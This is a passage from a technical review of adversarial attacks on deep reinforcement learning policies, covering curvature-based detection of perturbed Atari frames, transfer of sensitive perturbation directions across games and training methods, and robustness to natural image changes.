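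Ordinary and attacked observations should differ because different processes produce them. Training adjusts the network's weights to suit many states at once, and nothing in it makes the loss flat around any particular frame. An attacker adjusts the frame itself until the network strongly prefers the wrong action, while keeping it close to the original. Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen model this as finding a local minimum of the loss for the wrong action plus a penalty for distance. This total can't curve downwards in any direction at a local minimum, so if the penalty curves upwards by at most $c$, the loss can't curve downwards by more than $c$. Real attacks don't always reach a local minimum, so the proof helps explain why the method works but doesn't guarantee that it will. In the experiments, though, the measured curvature was generally negative for ordinary frames and clearly higher for attacked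 ones.

Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen tested the detector on seven Atari games, using only standard policies. They set the threshold so that 1% of unperturbed observations triggered a false alarm, and measured the share of perturbed observations it detected.

| Attack | Pong | Lowest of the seven games | Highest of the seven games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-sign step | 100% | 99.4% (Boxing) | 100% |
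| Nesterov momentum | 100% | 86.5% (Boxing) | 100% |
| DeepFool | 88.9% | 86.0% (Seaquest) | 99.6% (RoadRunner) |
| Carlini–Wagner | 85.0% | 71.3% (Robotank) | 98.8% (RoadRunner) |
| Elastic net | 73.6% | 68.7% (Seaquest) | 94.3% (RoadRunner) |
| Carlini–Wagner, adapted to evade the detector | 71.2% | 38.1% (Seaquest) | 84.9% (RoadRunner) |

A simpler version, which adds random noise and measures how much the loss changes, detected between 12% and 79% of the ordinary Carlini–Wagner perturbations. An older method from image classification detected at most 12%.

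The bottom row shows the most important test, because an attacker who knows about a detector can optimise against it. Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen added the detector's statistic to the quantity that the Carlini–Wagner attack minimises, ran the attack for up to 30,000 steps, and searched over its settings. They kept only settings that reduced the attack's impact on the agent's performance by at most a tenth. They also tried feature matching, which makes the network's outputs on a perturbed frame resemble those on an ordinary frame where the agent prefers a different action. Feature matching cut the older detector's detection rate to below 2% in the six games tested, while the curvature detector's rate was still 86% to 99%.

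If an attacker perturbed every frame and the alarms were independent, a detection rate of 38% per observation would give a chance of over 99% of at least one alarm in ten frames. But successive frames are similar, so misses are likely to come in runs, and Kos and Song had shown that an attacker can do more damage by choosing the right moments than by attacking at random. At a false alarm rate of 1% per observation, an undisturbed game of 1,000 steps would produce about ten false alarms.

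*Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2021) presents a detector for Atari agents that learns how an agent's actions normally follow one another and raises an alarm when that pattern changes. It predates Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen's method, although they describe theirs as the first for detecting adversarial manipulation in deep reinforcement learning. The earlier detector worked against every attack tried in Pong but had a high rate of false alarms in Breakout. It also needs several actions to detect a change, whereas the curvature statistic is computed for each frame separately.

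More recent detectors use other signals. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, covers methods that model sequences of actions and methods that separate the traces of a perturbation from the state of the game inside the network. *PolicyGuard* (2026) scores the uncertainty at each step to detect *backdoors*, weaknesses that someone planted during training. In its single-player tests, the trigger was a 3×3 patch of random pixels in a corner of the screen. A planted trigger is a simpler target than a non-robust feature in one respect, because the experimenters know which pattern the policy responds to.

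None of these alarms identifies a non-robust feature. A perturbation that exploits a quirk of one network, as in Nakkiran's example, could raise the curvature statistic as much as one that reverses a useful pattern.

### Which tests show that a policy uses a feature?

The Atari methods support claims of different strength, and each leaves something out.

| Method | What a positive result establishes | What it leaves open |
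|---|---|---|
| KMAP | The chosen action depends on one pixel | Whether a small change would have the same effect |
| Minimal perturbations | A small change switches the action in one state | Whether the switch costs any reward |
| RA-NLD | Preferences are unstable along one direction across many states | Whether a constant push that way lowers the return |
| Curvature detector | An observation resembles the product of an attack | Which pattern the attack exploits |

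A policy relies on a non-robust feature only if the pattern is also informative about reward in undisturbed play, and none of the four methods tests this. Some studies from 2025 and 2026 come closer to showing that an agent uses a specific feature, because they change that feature and observe what the agent does.

Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, traced agents' outputs back to the pixels that contributed to them and added up the contributions for each object on the screen. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball to knock out bricks, about 60% of the contributions in DQN agents came from the bricks, compared with about 20% in agents trained with PPO or A2C. To test whether this difference affected play, they changed the bricks' colour. The DQN agents' scores collapsed almost completely, while the PPO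 and A2C agents played about as well as before. Recolouring the score display and a wall, which together covered about as many pixels as the bricks, had no measurable effect on any of the agents.

This is good evidence that the DQN agents depended on the colour of the bricks, since both the map and the behaviour differed between algorithms as we would expect if they did. Maps made with three other methods also showed that the DQN agents relied heavily on the bricks. These results aren't evidence of a non-robust feature in the narrow sense, because anyone can see that the bricks have changed colour. Beylier and colleagues note that attention maps alone can't establish whether a policy uses a feature, and cite an earlier finding that researchers had tested only 7% of the claims they based on such maps.

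The same paper gives an example of a policy that depends on a feature that isn't useful. Beylier and colleagues trained Pong agents with a second ball that never affected the reward. The agents kept responding to it, and in tests where they could reach only one of the two balls, they still sometimes chose the useless one. A test that only checks whether behaviour depends on a pattern would correctly count this ball as a feature the policy uses, even though the ball carried no information about reward.

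Intervening inside the network allows a more precise test. Several groups now train sparse autoencoders on policies, as Gorton and Lewis did on image classifiers. *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) does this for an agent that plays a puzzle game. It also trains the features to predict the agent's action preferences, and checks them against human concepts such as the shape the agent selected. For robots, *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) compares features with events in the robot's behaviour, and cautions that policies may not form cleanly separated features.

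Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, went further by forcing features on. They studied three robot policies that take camera images and a written instruction. They used a fixed rule to name each feature from a list of concepts, such as "bowl grasped" or "arm going down next", and accepted a name only if the concept was true at least 90% of the time the feature was active in new episodes. They then held one feature at a high value while a simulated robot moved. In OpenVLA, one of the three policies, this raised the share of steps in which the robot moved in the named direction from at most 25% to at least 92% for 12 of the 14 motion concepts. Holding other features at a similar level, or pushing the activations in random directions, had little effect.

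In the same test on another policy, π0.5, a feature named for movement in the +x direction was active when the robot was about to move that way. But forcing it on lowered the share of steps in that direction from 36% to 6%, compared with 48% for random features. A feature in an Atari policy could likewise predict an action but suppress it when forced on, so finding that a pattern accompanies an action doesn't show what changing the pattern would do.

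Ahmed and colleagues also used the named features to detect failures while the robot was working. In simulation with π0.5, their monitor caught 99% of failures and raised false alarms in 3% of successful episodes, compared with 95% and 6% for a monitor that used all the network's activations. It was much less reliable on a physical robot, where chance could explain the main results. Explaining the failures was even harder, and the written diagnosis named the right type of failure in only 15 of 48 OpenVLA cases.

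These robot policies learn mostly by imitating demonstrations, whereas Atari agents learn from reward. But researchers could run an equivalent experiment on a DQN by finding an internal feature that responds to one of Korkmaz's sensitive directions, forcing it on or off in undisturbed play, and measuring the change in score. Choosing names from a list in advance, as Ahmed and colleagues did, would not help to find that feature, because a faint pattern of pixels that means nothing to people would not be on the list, however much the policy relied on it.

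## Are the same weaknesses shared across states, games and training methods?

In the 2022 paper that defined sensitive directions, Korkmaz tested whether policies share them by computing a perturbation in one setting and applying it in another. The perturbation should also harm other policies if many of them learn to depend on the same pattern. If the direction is only a quirk of one network, it should do little harm to another policy, especially one that plays a different game.

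### One direction for every observation

The test has four steps:

1. Let a policy play an episode, pick one observation at random, and use Carlini–Wagner or the elastic-net method to find a small perturbation that makes the policy switch to a worse action there.
2. Keep the direction $v$ of that perturbation and rescale it to a fixed length $\kappa$.
3. Start a new episode and add the same perturbation to every observation $s'_i$:

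$$s_i^* = s_i' + \kappa\, \frac{v}{\|v\|_2}$$

4. Do the same with random Gaussian noise of length $\kappa$, as a control.

The new episode can come from the same game, a different game, or a policy trained with a different method. For comparison, Korkmaz also computed a fresh perturbation for every frame. The table gives the impact on standard double Q-learning policies, averaged over ten episodes, where 0 means no loss and 1 means the score fell to the minimum.

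| Game | Elastic net, fresh each frame | Elastic net, one direction | Elastic net, from another game | Carlini–Wagner, fresh each frame | Carlini–Wagner, one direction | Carlini–Wagner, from another game | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BankHeist | 0.646 | 0.764 | 0.496 | 0.694 | 0.118 | 0.022 | 0.078 |
| RoadRunner | 0.821 | 0.961 | 0.816 | 0.876 | 0.649 | 0.919 | 0.027 |
| JamesBond | 0.098 | 0.612 | 0.910 | 0.038 | 0.019 | 0.304 | 0.038 |
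| CrazyClimber | 0.750 | 0.980 | 0.993 | 0.646 | 0.956 | 0.036 | 0.054 |
| TimePilot | 0.815 | 0.517 | 0.312 | 0.334 | 0.228 | 0.017 | 0.031 |
| Pong | 0.995 | 1.0 | 0.946 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.966 | 0.045 |

A direction found with the elastic-net method from a single random state harmed the policy throughout another episode of the same game. The impact was above 0.5 in all six games, including 0.961 in RoadRunner and 1.0 in Pong.

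In five of the six games, the fixed direction also did more harm than a new perturbation for each frame. Much of the harm comes from repeating the same mistake. In JamesBond, Korkmaz explains, the new perturbations made the agent choose different wrong actions from frame to frame, while the fixed one kept pushing it towards the same action, so it couldn't jump far enough to clear the obstacles. In CrazyClimber, repeating one action left the agent stuck in a position from which almost any other action would probably have freed it.

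Directions from other games were harmful too. In JamesBond, a direction from another game had an impact of 0.910, well above the 0.612 for a direction from JamesBond itself. This is odd if impact measures how much a policy relies on a feature of its own game. The weakest elastic-net result was in TimePilot, where the impact was 0.312 with a standard error of 0.118, only about two standard errors above the impact of noise.

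Korkmaz also compared pairs of games. Directions from RoadRunner harmed policies in other games, and directions from other games harmed the RoadRunner policy. In *Adversarial Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a summary of the paper, Korkmaz reports no correlation between the visual similarity of two games and the harm that a transferred direction does. This counts against the simplest explanation, that policies share weaknesses because their screens look similar, though a similarity score for whole images could miss a faint pattern that two games have in common. The policies also used the same learning algorithm, so transfer between games doesn't by itself show that the environments cause the shared weaknesses.

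The standard errors are mostly small, but they may not capture how much the result depends on the state the direction came from. Korkmaz does not state whether each of the ten episodes used a new direction. If all ten used the same one, the errors would measure only how much the score varies between episodes.

### How much depends on the method

Transfer between games mostly disappears with Carlini–Wagner perturbations. The impact falls from 0.496 to 0.022 in BankHeist, from 0.993 to 0.036 in CrazyClimber and from 0.312 to 0.017 in TimePilot, and these lower values are no worse than the impact of random noise. The impact remains high only in RoadRunner and Pong, with a smaller effect in JamesBond.

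Even within BankHeist, a single Carlini–Wagner direction had an impact of only 0.118, compared with 0.694 for perturbations computed afresh for each frame. The method found weaknesses in most states, but the direction that worked in one state did little in others. A claim that policies share weaknesses across games therefore has to specify how the experimenter found the directions.

Korkmaz concludes that the elastic-net method identifies sensitive directions more consistently. One reason may be that its perturbations are sparser. Huang and colleagues found something similar in 2017. They limited the total change to the image but let the attack concentrate it in a few pixels. Perturbations computed this way on a policy trained with one algorithm harmed policies trained with another almost as much as perturbations computed on those policies directly. Perturbations spread over the whole image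 lost more of their effect when transferred. A sparse attack produced the fake ball in Pong, which would plausibly fool any policy that plays the game.

Rescaling to a fixed Euclidean length makes the difference between sparse and dense perturbations larger. With a length of 0.5 and a single frame of 7,056 pixels, a perturbation spread evenly over the whole frame changes each pixel by about 0.006, or one and a half grey levels, while one spread over only 25 pixels changes each by 0.1, or about 25 grey levels. The sparse perturbation may be a small visible mark that stays on the screen for the whole game.

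Gaussian noise is a poor control for this because it spreads the change over every pixel. A better control, which Korkmaz did not run, would move the elastic-net perturbation's pixel changes to random positions, keeping its length, sparsity and largest change the same. If this shuffled version did as much harm as the original, the policies would be vulnerable to large changes to a few pixels, wherever they are, and the particular direction would matter little.

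### Which actions the agent switches to

A drop in score shows that a perturbation is harmful, but not why. A perturbation that scrambled the agent's choices would lower the score as much as one that altered a feature the policy uses. Korkmaz therefore recorded two actions at every step of a perturbed episode, the one the agent took and the one it would have taken on the clean observation. Let $P(a,c)$ be the share of steps on which the agent would have taken $a$ but took $c$. Then the share of changed actions that went to a particular action $b$ is

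$$\frac{\sum_{a \neq b} P(a,b)}{\sum_{a \neq c} P(a,c)}$$

In JamesBond, 34.5% of the actions changed by the perturbation became action 12. The share that became a single action was 70.8% in CrazyClimber, 38.0% in BankHeist and 18.5% in TimePilot. In RoadRunner, two actions that both move the player left together received 27.9%, compared with about 11% if the changes had been spread evenly across the game's 18 actions.

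A consistent shift towards one action is better evidence of a feature than a lower score, because scrambling the agent's choices can lower the score but would not produce a consistent shift. The agent faces many different situations during an episode, so if adding $v$ moves it towards the same action in most of them, the network responds to $v$ in a stable way.

CrazyClimber has the highest percentage, 70.8%, but the 34.5% in JamesBond is more convincing evidence. The CrazyClimber agent got stuck in one position, and if it spent much of the episode there, the 70.8% would largely count one decision many times over. Most of its switches were also from a single action. In JamesBond, the agent switched to action 12 from many of the different actions it would have taken on clean frames. The perturbation also hardly changed how often it would have chosen each action on clean frames, which suggests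 that the agent still encountered a normal mix of situations.

Alternatively, action 12 may be the JamesBond policy's usual second choice, in which case anything that weakened the first choice would shift the policy towards it. One could test this by increasing the Gaussian noise until it changes as many actions as the perturbation does, then comparing which actions replace the original ones in each case.

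### Would a steady push towards one action hurt any policy?

In most games, a persistent error would probably hurt any policy, however it was trained. A Pong paddle that keeps moving up, for example, will miss nearly every ball. Pong is therefore a poor test of whether policies share weaknesses, because almost any persistent error makes a policy lose all 21 points. Korkmaz tested whether sensitive directions carry over between network designs only in Pong, with four variants of double Q-learning. The impact was 1.0 for all four with a direction from Pong and at least 0.966 with a direction from another game.

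It's also possible to build such a push on purpose. *CopyCAT*, an attack covered in the survey *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (2024), computes one fixed mask for each action the attacker might want. The mask maximises the average probability of that action over a set of recorded observations:

$$\max_{\delta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\, \pi(a \mid x + \delta) \,\right]$$

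The attacker then adds the mask for the desired action to whatever the agent observes. If such masks exist for many actions, it is less surprising to find one direction that consistently produces one action, and that direction's effect on the score is weak evidence of what the policy learned from the game.

Korkmaz's result still adds to this, because the elastic-net perturbation only had to change the action in one state but turned out to work in others, whereas CopyCAT searches for a mask that works in many states. An experimenter could test how much of the lost score the repeated action explains by leaving the observations unchanged and replacing the same share of the agent's actions with action 12. If the score fell as far as it did under the perturbation, the impact would mostly measure how much that action lowers the score in JamesBond, and the action shift would be the only evidence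 about features.

### From standard to adversarially trained policies

Korkmaz also computed directions on standard policies and added them to the observations of policies trained with SA-DDQN. The first column below repeats the elastic-net results for standard policies.

| Game | Standard policy, direction from the same game | SA-DDQN, direction from the same game | SA-DDQN, direction from another game | SA-DDQN, noise |
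|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoadRunner | 0.961 | 0.397 | 0.546 | 0.023 |
| Pong | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.659 | 0.019 |
| BankHeist | 0.764 | 0.758 | 0.241 | 0.061 |

The directions did far more harm than noise in all three games, even though they were computed without the SA-DDQN policy. In BankHeist and Pong, the SA-DDQN policy lost about as much as the standard one. In RoadRunner, it lost less than half as much. A direction from a standard CrazyClimber policy did more harm in RoadRunner (0.546) than one from a standard RoadRunner policy (0.397). The direction for the cross-game Pong test also came from CrazyClimber.

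Korkmaz concludes that the two kinds of policy "share the exact same high-sensitivity directions". The experiment supports only the weaker claim that some directions that harm standard policies also harm SA-DDQN policies. It doesn't compare these directions with the SA-DDQN policies' own most sensitive directions, which RA-NLD later found in different places. Nor does it test whether directions from SA-DDQN policies harm standard ones. The paper also doesn't state which method produced the perturbations for this test, which matters because the two methods differ so much in BankHeist.

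### Are the perturbations within the certified radius?

Korkmaz says these results reveal the vulnerabilities of certified policies. Whether they contradict the certificates depends on the size of the perturbations, but the paper gives no number for $\kappa$. It says only that $\kappa$ is small enough for Gaussian noise of that length to be harmless.

Zhang and colleagues trained and certified SA-DQN for changes of at most 1/255 in each pixel, which limits a perturbation of a single frame to a Euclidean length of about 0.33. Harmless noise can be longer than that. In *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, random noise of up to 0.01 per pixel caused no significant drop in the scores of standard agents. Changing every pixel by 0.01 gives a length of 0.84, two and a half times the certified maximum. A much shorter perturbation can also exceed the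 per-pixel limit if it is sparse. A perturbation of length 0.33 spread evenly over 100 pixels changes each one by about eight grey levels, eight times the limit.

Zhang and colleagues certified every action of their Pong agent. If the SA-DDQN policy in the 2022 experiment was as well certified, a perturbation that made it lose the whole game must have exceeded one grey level in at least some pixels. The transfer results therefore almost certainly show how SA-DDQN behaves beyond its training radius, and do not contradict its guarantee.

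How far beyond makes a great difference. *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations* also tests the SA-DQN agents that Zhang and colleagues published, applying a single perturbation to every observation in an episode. The table shows the scores for one such attack, whose perturbation was computed on the SA-DQN agents themselves.

| Largest change per pixel | In grey levels | Pong | Freeway |
|---|---|---|---|
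| No attack | 0 | 21.0 | 30.0 |
| 0.01 | 2.6 | 21.0 | 30.0 |
| 0.02 | 5.1 | −20.6 | 29.4 |
| 0.05 | 12.8 | −20.6 | 21.1 |

The Pong agent's score collapsed between $\kappa = 0.01$ and $\kappa = 0.02$, much as it did under PGD. An SA-DDQN policy might therefore seem to have lost a standard policy's weakness if $\kappa$ is below this narrow range, or to have kept it entirely if $\kappa$ is above it. In Freeway, the agent kept more than two thirds of its score even under the largest perturbation.

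### Evidence from other researchers

No other group appears to have repeated the experiment across Atari games, so that result comes from one paper covering six games. *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations* independently supports the finding that one perturbation can work across many states of the same game. Its Pong, Breakout and Freeway agents, trained with DQN, PPO and A2C, all lost more than half their return to a fixed perturbation of 0.004 per pixel. The researchers computed that perturbation from the important states of a whole episode, which is easier than starting from one random state. A fresh gradient-sign perturbation for each observation did even more damage than the fixed one, which was not the case in most of Korkmaz's elastic-net results. This may be because Korkmaz's fresh perturbations aimed only at the nearest change of action.

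Perturbations also transfer between policies trained on the same task, though unevenly. In *Vulnerability of Deep Reinforcement Learning to Policy Induction Attacks* (2017), more than 70% of the perturbations computed on one Q-network also affected a second one that had learned from the same stored experience. In *Robustness to Adversarial Attacks in Learning-Enabled Controllers* (2020), which covers simulated robots, 98% of the adversarial states found for a PPO policy in the Hopper task also worked against an A2C policy, but only 13% of those found for the A2C policy worked against the PPO policy. The A2C policy may just have been easier to fool, since the two figures should be closer if transfer measured only how many weaknesses the policies share.

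Some weaknesses, however, are specific to one policy. Tekgul and Asokan (2023), in *FLARE*, used fixed perturbations as fingerprints to identify stolen copies of a policy, which works only if separately trained policies respond differently. They trained policies for Pong and MsPacman and found perturbations that made a policy and its copy choose the same wrong actions, while separately trained policies mostly chose other actions. This doesn't show that most weaknesses are specific to one policy, because they searched for perturbations with this property.

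Tekgul and Asokan ran a more telling test without that requirement. They computed perturbations of up to 0.05 per pixel on one DQN policy for Pong. Under these perturbations, the most similar of the other DQN policies chose the same action as the first on 37% of steps, and the rest did so on only 1% on average. For PPO policies, both figures were 56%. The low agreement among DQN policies makes it harder to argue that those trained on Pong all share a feature that points to the same action. It doesn't mean that the perturbations are harmless, because two policies can fail in different ways.

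Tekgul and Asokan also tested how adversarial training affects these weaknesses. After 200 more episodes of ordinary training, a copied Pong DQN still agreed with the original on 90% of steps under the fingerprint perturbations. After fine-tuning with RADIAL, agreement fell to 4% with no loss of score. In MsPacman, agreement after RADIAL fine-tuning was 59% for the best agent. RADIAL therefore removed the shared weaknesses in Pong even though the copies started from the original's weights. Korkmaz's SA-DDQN policy for Pong did not resist transferred directions, but that test used a different training method and measured lost score rather than agreement. Adversarially trained Pong policies can still have such weaknesses. When Tekgul and Asokan computed new fingerprints on a RADIAL-trained policy, they found perturbations that still worked after further RADIAL training, with agreement of at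 least 84%.

Adversarial perturbations can also transfer between robot policies that learn from demonstrations instead of reward. In *How Vulnerable Is My Learned Policy?*, Kalra, Patil and colleagues (2025) computed one perturbation for all camera images and transferred it between five learning algorithms. It cut success by up to 88% in a cube-lifting task and by up to 99% and 100% in two harder tasks. Some pairs of algorithms showed little transfer, and policies that used diffusion or transformers generally held up better. Each attack stayed within a single task, so the study did not test transfer between environments.

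*Robustness as a Transferable Skill* (2026) is the closest recent parallel to Korkmaz's cross-game test, but it transfers a defence instead of an attack. The researchers made a robot policy robust on one suite of tasks and added the resulting update to policies for two other suites. Under an attack on both cameras, success rose from 22.2% to 87.2% on one suite and from 10.0% to 68.6% on the other. For one update to protect several policies, their weaknesses must have something in common. But reusing an update also requires policies with compatible weights, which usually means that they started from the same model. Atari policies trained from scratch on different games don't share a starting model.

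## Does adversarial training protect against ordinary changes in the picture?

The transfer tests used perturbations computed to mislead a policy. Pictures also change for ordinary reasons, such as a brighter screen, a tilted camera or a compressed video signal. Korkmaz (2023), in *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, tested Atari policies on such changes and concluded that adversarial training makes policies less robust to them than standard training does. Later tests support this conclusion for some changes and contradict it for others.

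### Six changes to a game frame

Korkmaz applied the same kind of change to every observation, without using any information about the policy:

- brightness and contrast, where each pixel value $s$ becomes $\alpha s + \beta$
- blur, where each pixel takes the median value of the 3 × 3 or 5 × 5 block around it
- rotation by 1.4 to 5 degrees
- a shift of one or two pixels
- compression artefacts, which come from losing fine detail
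- a change of perspective that moves no corner of the picture by more than three pixels

The table compares these changes with Carlini–Wagner perturbations, which do use the policy's network. All the policies had standard training, and each figure is an average over ten runs. The distances measure how different the changed frame looks from the original.

| Game | Impact, Carlini–Wagner | Impact, natural changes | Distance, Carlini–Wagner | Distance, natural changes |
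|---|---|---|---|---|
| BankHeist | 0.982 | 0.966–0.998 | 0.066 | 0.024–0.167 |
| JamesBond | 0.451 | 0.635–0.913 | 0.262 | 0.011–0.133 |
| Pong | 0.995 | 0.962–1.0 | 0.613 | 0.014–0.251 |
| Riverraid | 0.928 | 0.803–0.968 | 0.271 | 0.042–0.225 |
| TimePilot | 0.567 | 0.578–0.663 | 0.134 | 0.044–0.201 |

The natural changes did about as much harm as the attack. In TimePilot the standard errors are 0.15 to 0.27, so the differences there mean little. But in BankHeist, rotating the picture by 1.4 degrees cut a standard policy's score from full to almost nothing, so such a policy can evidently fail even when no one is searching for its weak points.

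### What counts as imperceptible

SA-DDQN limits how much each pixel may change, and by that measure even shifting the whole picture by one pixel is a large change. Where a white ball meets a dark background, some pixels can change by more than 100 grey levels, although the picture looks nearly the same.

Korkmaz therefore uses a *perceptual distance* called LPIPS, which compares how an image-recognition network responds to the two pictures. It takes the network's activations $y$ at several layers, normalises them, weights each channel by a fixed vector $w_l$ and adds up the squared differences:

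$$d(s,\hat{s}) = \sum_l \frac{1}{H_l W_l} \sum_{h,w} \left\| w_l \odot \left(y^l_{s,hw} - y^l_{\hat{s},hw}\right) \right\|_2^2$$

Here $H_l$ and $W_l$ are the height and width of layer $l$. This distance approximates human judgements of similarity better than pixel differences do. In 27 of the 30 combinations of game and natural change, the changed frame was closer to the original than the Carlini–Wagner frame was.

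That comparison depends on how strong the adversarial perturbation is. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning*, measured the same distance in Freeway. It was 0.0018 for a PGD perturbation of one grey level, the size SA-DQN trains against, and 0.035, about 20 times as much, for rotating the picture by one degree. So Korkmaz's changes seem to be smaller than some strong attacks but much larger than the perturbations adversarial training was designed for.

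Sun and colleagues also dispute that all the changes are imperceptible. They accept that small ones are, but say that people can easily notice a three-degree rotation or a shift of one pixel along one axis and two along the other in Pong. Some of the brightness settings look even easier to notice. For Riverraid, Korkmaz used $\alpha = 2.4$ and $\beta = -275$, which turns everything darker than about 115 completely black if pixel values run from 0 to 255.

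### Standard, SA-DDQN and RADIAL policies

Korkmaz then applied the same changes, at the same strengths, to policies trained with SA-DDQN and RADIAL. The table gives the impact.

| Change | BankHeist, standard | BankHeist, SA-DDQN | BankHeist, RADIAL | Pong, standard | Pong, SA-DDQN | Pong, RADIAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness and contrast | 0.971 | 0.881 | 0.959 | 0.996 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
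| Compression | 0.984 | 0.960 | 1.0 | 0.962 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Perspective | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.996 | 0.992 | 1.0 |
| Blur | 0.983 | 0.003 | 0.985 | 1.0 | 0.805 | 0.901 |
| Rotation | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.992 | 0.99 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Shift | 0.989 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

These results can't show that standard training is more robust. Of the 36 impacts, 32 are 0.95 or higher, meaning the policy lost nearly everything it could. The changes were strong enough to ruin the standard policies, which left almost no room for the other policies to do worse. Two policies that both score zero may still differ greatly in how large a change they can withstand.

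The four lower figures all belong to adversarially trained policies. In BankHeist, blur had almost no effect on the SA-DDQN policy (an impact of 0.003) but severely impaired the standard policy (0.983). The standard policy's largest advantage in the table is 0.038, for compression in Pong, and its standard error there is 0.032. On these figures alone, adversarial training looks slightly better.

The main evidence for standard training is a separate test in which Korkmaz varied the strength of brightness, contrast, rotation and compression changes. With brightness offsets $\beta$ between 3.1 and 20, the impact on the adversarially trained policy was close to 1.0, while the impact on the standard policy was negligible. Korkmaz reports that standard policies were more robust across a wide range of settings. This test is much better evidence than the table because the changes are weak enough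 that one kind of policy still works.

If $\beta$ counts grey levels, an offset of 3.1 is surprisingly small, only about three times the radius that SA-DDQN trains for. A collapse at that offset would fit SA-DQN's heavy losses under PGD at five grey levels in Pong and RoadRunner. In BankHeist, however, SA-DQN kept 91% of its score at the same radius, which allows every uniform brightening of up to five levels. If SA-DQN failed there at an offset of 3.1, PGD would have missed a very simple attack. The point at which brightness becomes harmful probably varies between games and between trained networks, as the radius for adversarial perturbations does.

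None of this contradicts SA-DDQN's certificates, since all these changes can exceed one grey level per pixel.

### Trading one frequency band for another

Korkmaz argues that adversarial training makes policies more resistant to high-frequency changes but, in doing so, makes them more vulnerable to changes at other frequencies, such as a shift in brightness.

The linear Pong example shows how this could happen. Suppose that its weights of 0.01 and −0.01 form a checkerboard pattern. Brightening the whole frame has no effect, because the contributions cancel, but a one-level change in the same checkerboard pattern flips the action. Now suppose that training makes every weight 0.001. The worst possible one-level change shifts the gap of 0.2 between "up" and "down" by only 0.03, so the network is robust at that radius. But brightening the whole frame by ten levels now shifts it by

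$$7{,}056 \times 0.001 \times \tfrac{10}{255} \approx 0.28$$

The action flips under a change that had no effect on the original network. A network with small weights of mixed signs would withstand both kinds of change, so the trade-off isn't inevitable.

For real policies, Korkmaz's evidence is a Fourier analysis of the changed frames. Carlini–Wagner perturbations add energy at high frequencies, compression removes it there, and brightness and perspective changes reduce it at low frequencies. This shows that the changes affect different frequency bands, but not that a policy's resistance to a change depends on the band. The effects on performance fit the explanation poorly. Korkmaz classes both blur and compression as high-frequency changes, yet in BankHeist the SA-DDQN policy withstood blur and collapsed under compression, while the RADIAL policy collapsed under both. Korkmaz's other studies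 found that adversarial training changes the frequencies of minimal perturbations and sensitive directions, though not in the same way in each study.

The evidence for image classifiers is more direct. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) added waves of one frequency at a time to CIFAR-10 images and measured the error rate. Adversarial training greatly improved resistance to high frequencies and slightly reduced it at the lowest ones. They also cite an earlier result in which adversarial training lowered accuracy under the most severe contrast change from 85.66% to 55.29%. When they filtered out high frequencies before classification, the classifier also got better at handling noise and blur and worse at handling fog and contrast changes. This makes a causal link more plausible than the spectra alone do.

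But frequency can't be the whole explanation. Yin and colleagues trained a classifier on noise with the same frequency profile as fog. It became more resistant to low-frequency waves, but its accuracy on images with the heaviest fog fell from 74.29% to 46.26%.

The trade-off also depends on the data. *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness* (Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues, 2021) found the trade-off on CIFAR-10, where standard classifiers were weakest at high frequencies and adversarially trained ones at low frequencies. On ImageNet and a smaller version of it, adversarial training improved robustness to attacks at all frequencies. *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs* (2025) again reports that low and middle frequencies are the ones that harm adversarially trained classifiers. One could find out which pattern Atari policies follow by adding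 waves of each frequency to the frames and measuring the return.

### The same changes in a 2025 retest

Sun and colleagues repeated four of Korkmaz's changes in November 2025. They tested a standard DQN, SA-DQN and DMBP, a defence that reconstructs the true frame from the agent's recent observations before the policy receives it. DMBP does this with a diffusion model, a network that generates images by removing noise step by step. The table shows game scores. Without any change, the standard agent scores 21 in Pong and 34.1 in Freeway.

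| Change | Pong, standard | Pong, SA-DQN | Pong, DMBP | Freeway, standard | Freeway, SA-DQN | Freeway, DMBP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness and contrast | −21 | 11 | 20 | 23 | 25 | 27.2 |
| Blur | −21 | −20 | 20 | 18 | 27 | 33.2 |
| Rotation by 1 degree | −20 | −18 | 14.6 | 26.6 | 21 | 27.6 |
| Shift by 1 pixel | −21 | −21 | 17.8 | 26 | 24 | 27.2 |

SA-DQN did better than standard training under brightness and blur in both games, although its advantage under blur in Pong was only one point. Its score of 11 under the brightness change in Pong corresponds to an impact of about 0.24, compared with 1.0 for Korkmaz's SA-DDQN policy, so the strength of the change, the trained network or both must have differed. SA-DQN's results under brightness contradict a general claim that adversarial training makes policies worse at handling changes in brightness.

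In Freeway, SA-DQN scored lower than the standard agent when the picture rotated or shifted. Part of this gap comes from SA-DQN's lower score in ordinary play, which was 30 in Oikarinen and colleagues' tests. If it also scored 30 here, it lost nine points to rotation, compared with 7.5 for the standard agent, but six to the shift, compared with eight. Most of the reported standard deviations for these two agents are zero, so the runs may have repeated the same game.

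DMBP was better than both in every case, even though its diffusion model had trained only on unchanged frames. For larger rotations and shifts, it needed extra training on such changes. It then scored 20 in Pong with a rotation of three degrees and 18.8 with a shift of two pixels along one axis and one along the other. *Improving Robustness of Vision-Language-Action Models by Restoring Corrupted Visual Inputs* (2026) applies a similar idea to robots, using a separate network to restore damaged camera images. Repairing the picture has the advantage that the policy doesn't have to become insensitive to anything. *Defending Against Frequency-Based Attacks with Diffusion Models* (2025) argues for this kind of repair in image classification because classifiers trained against one type of perturbation often remain vulnerable to others.

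### Realistic frames that show the wrong thing

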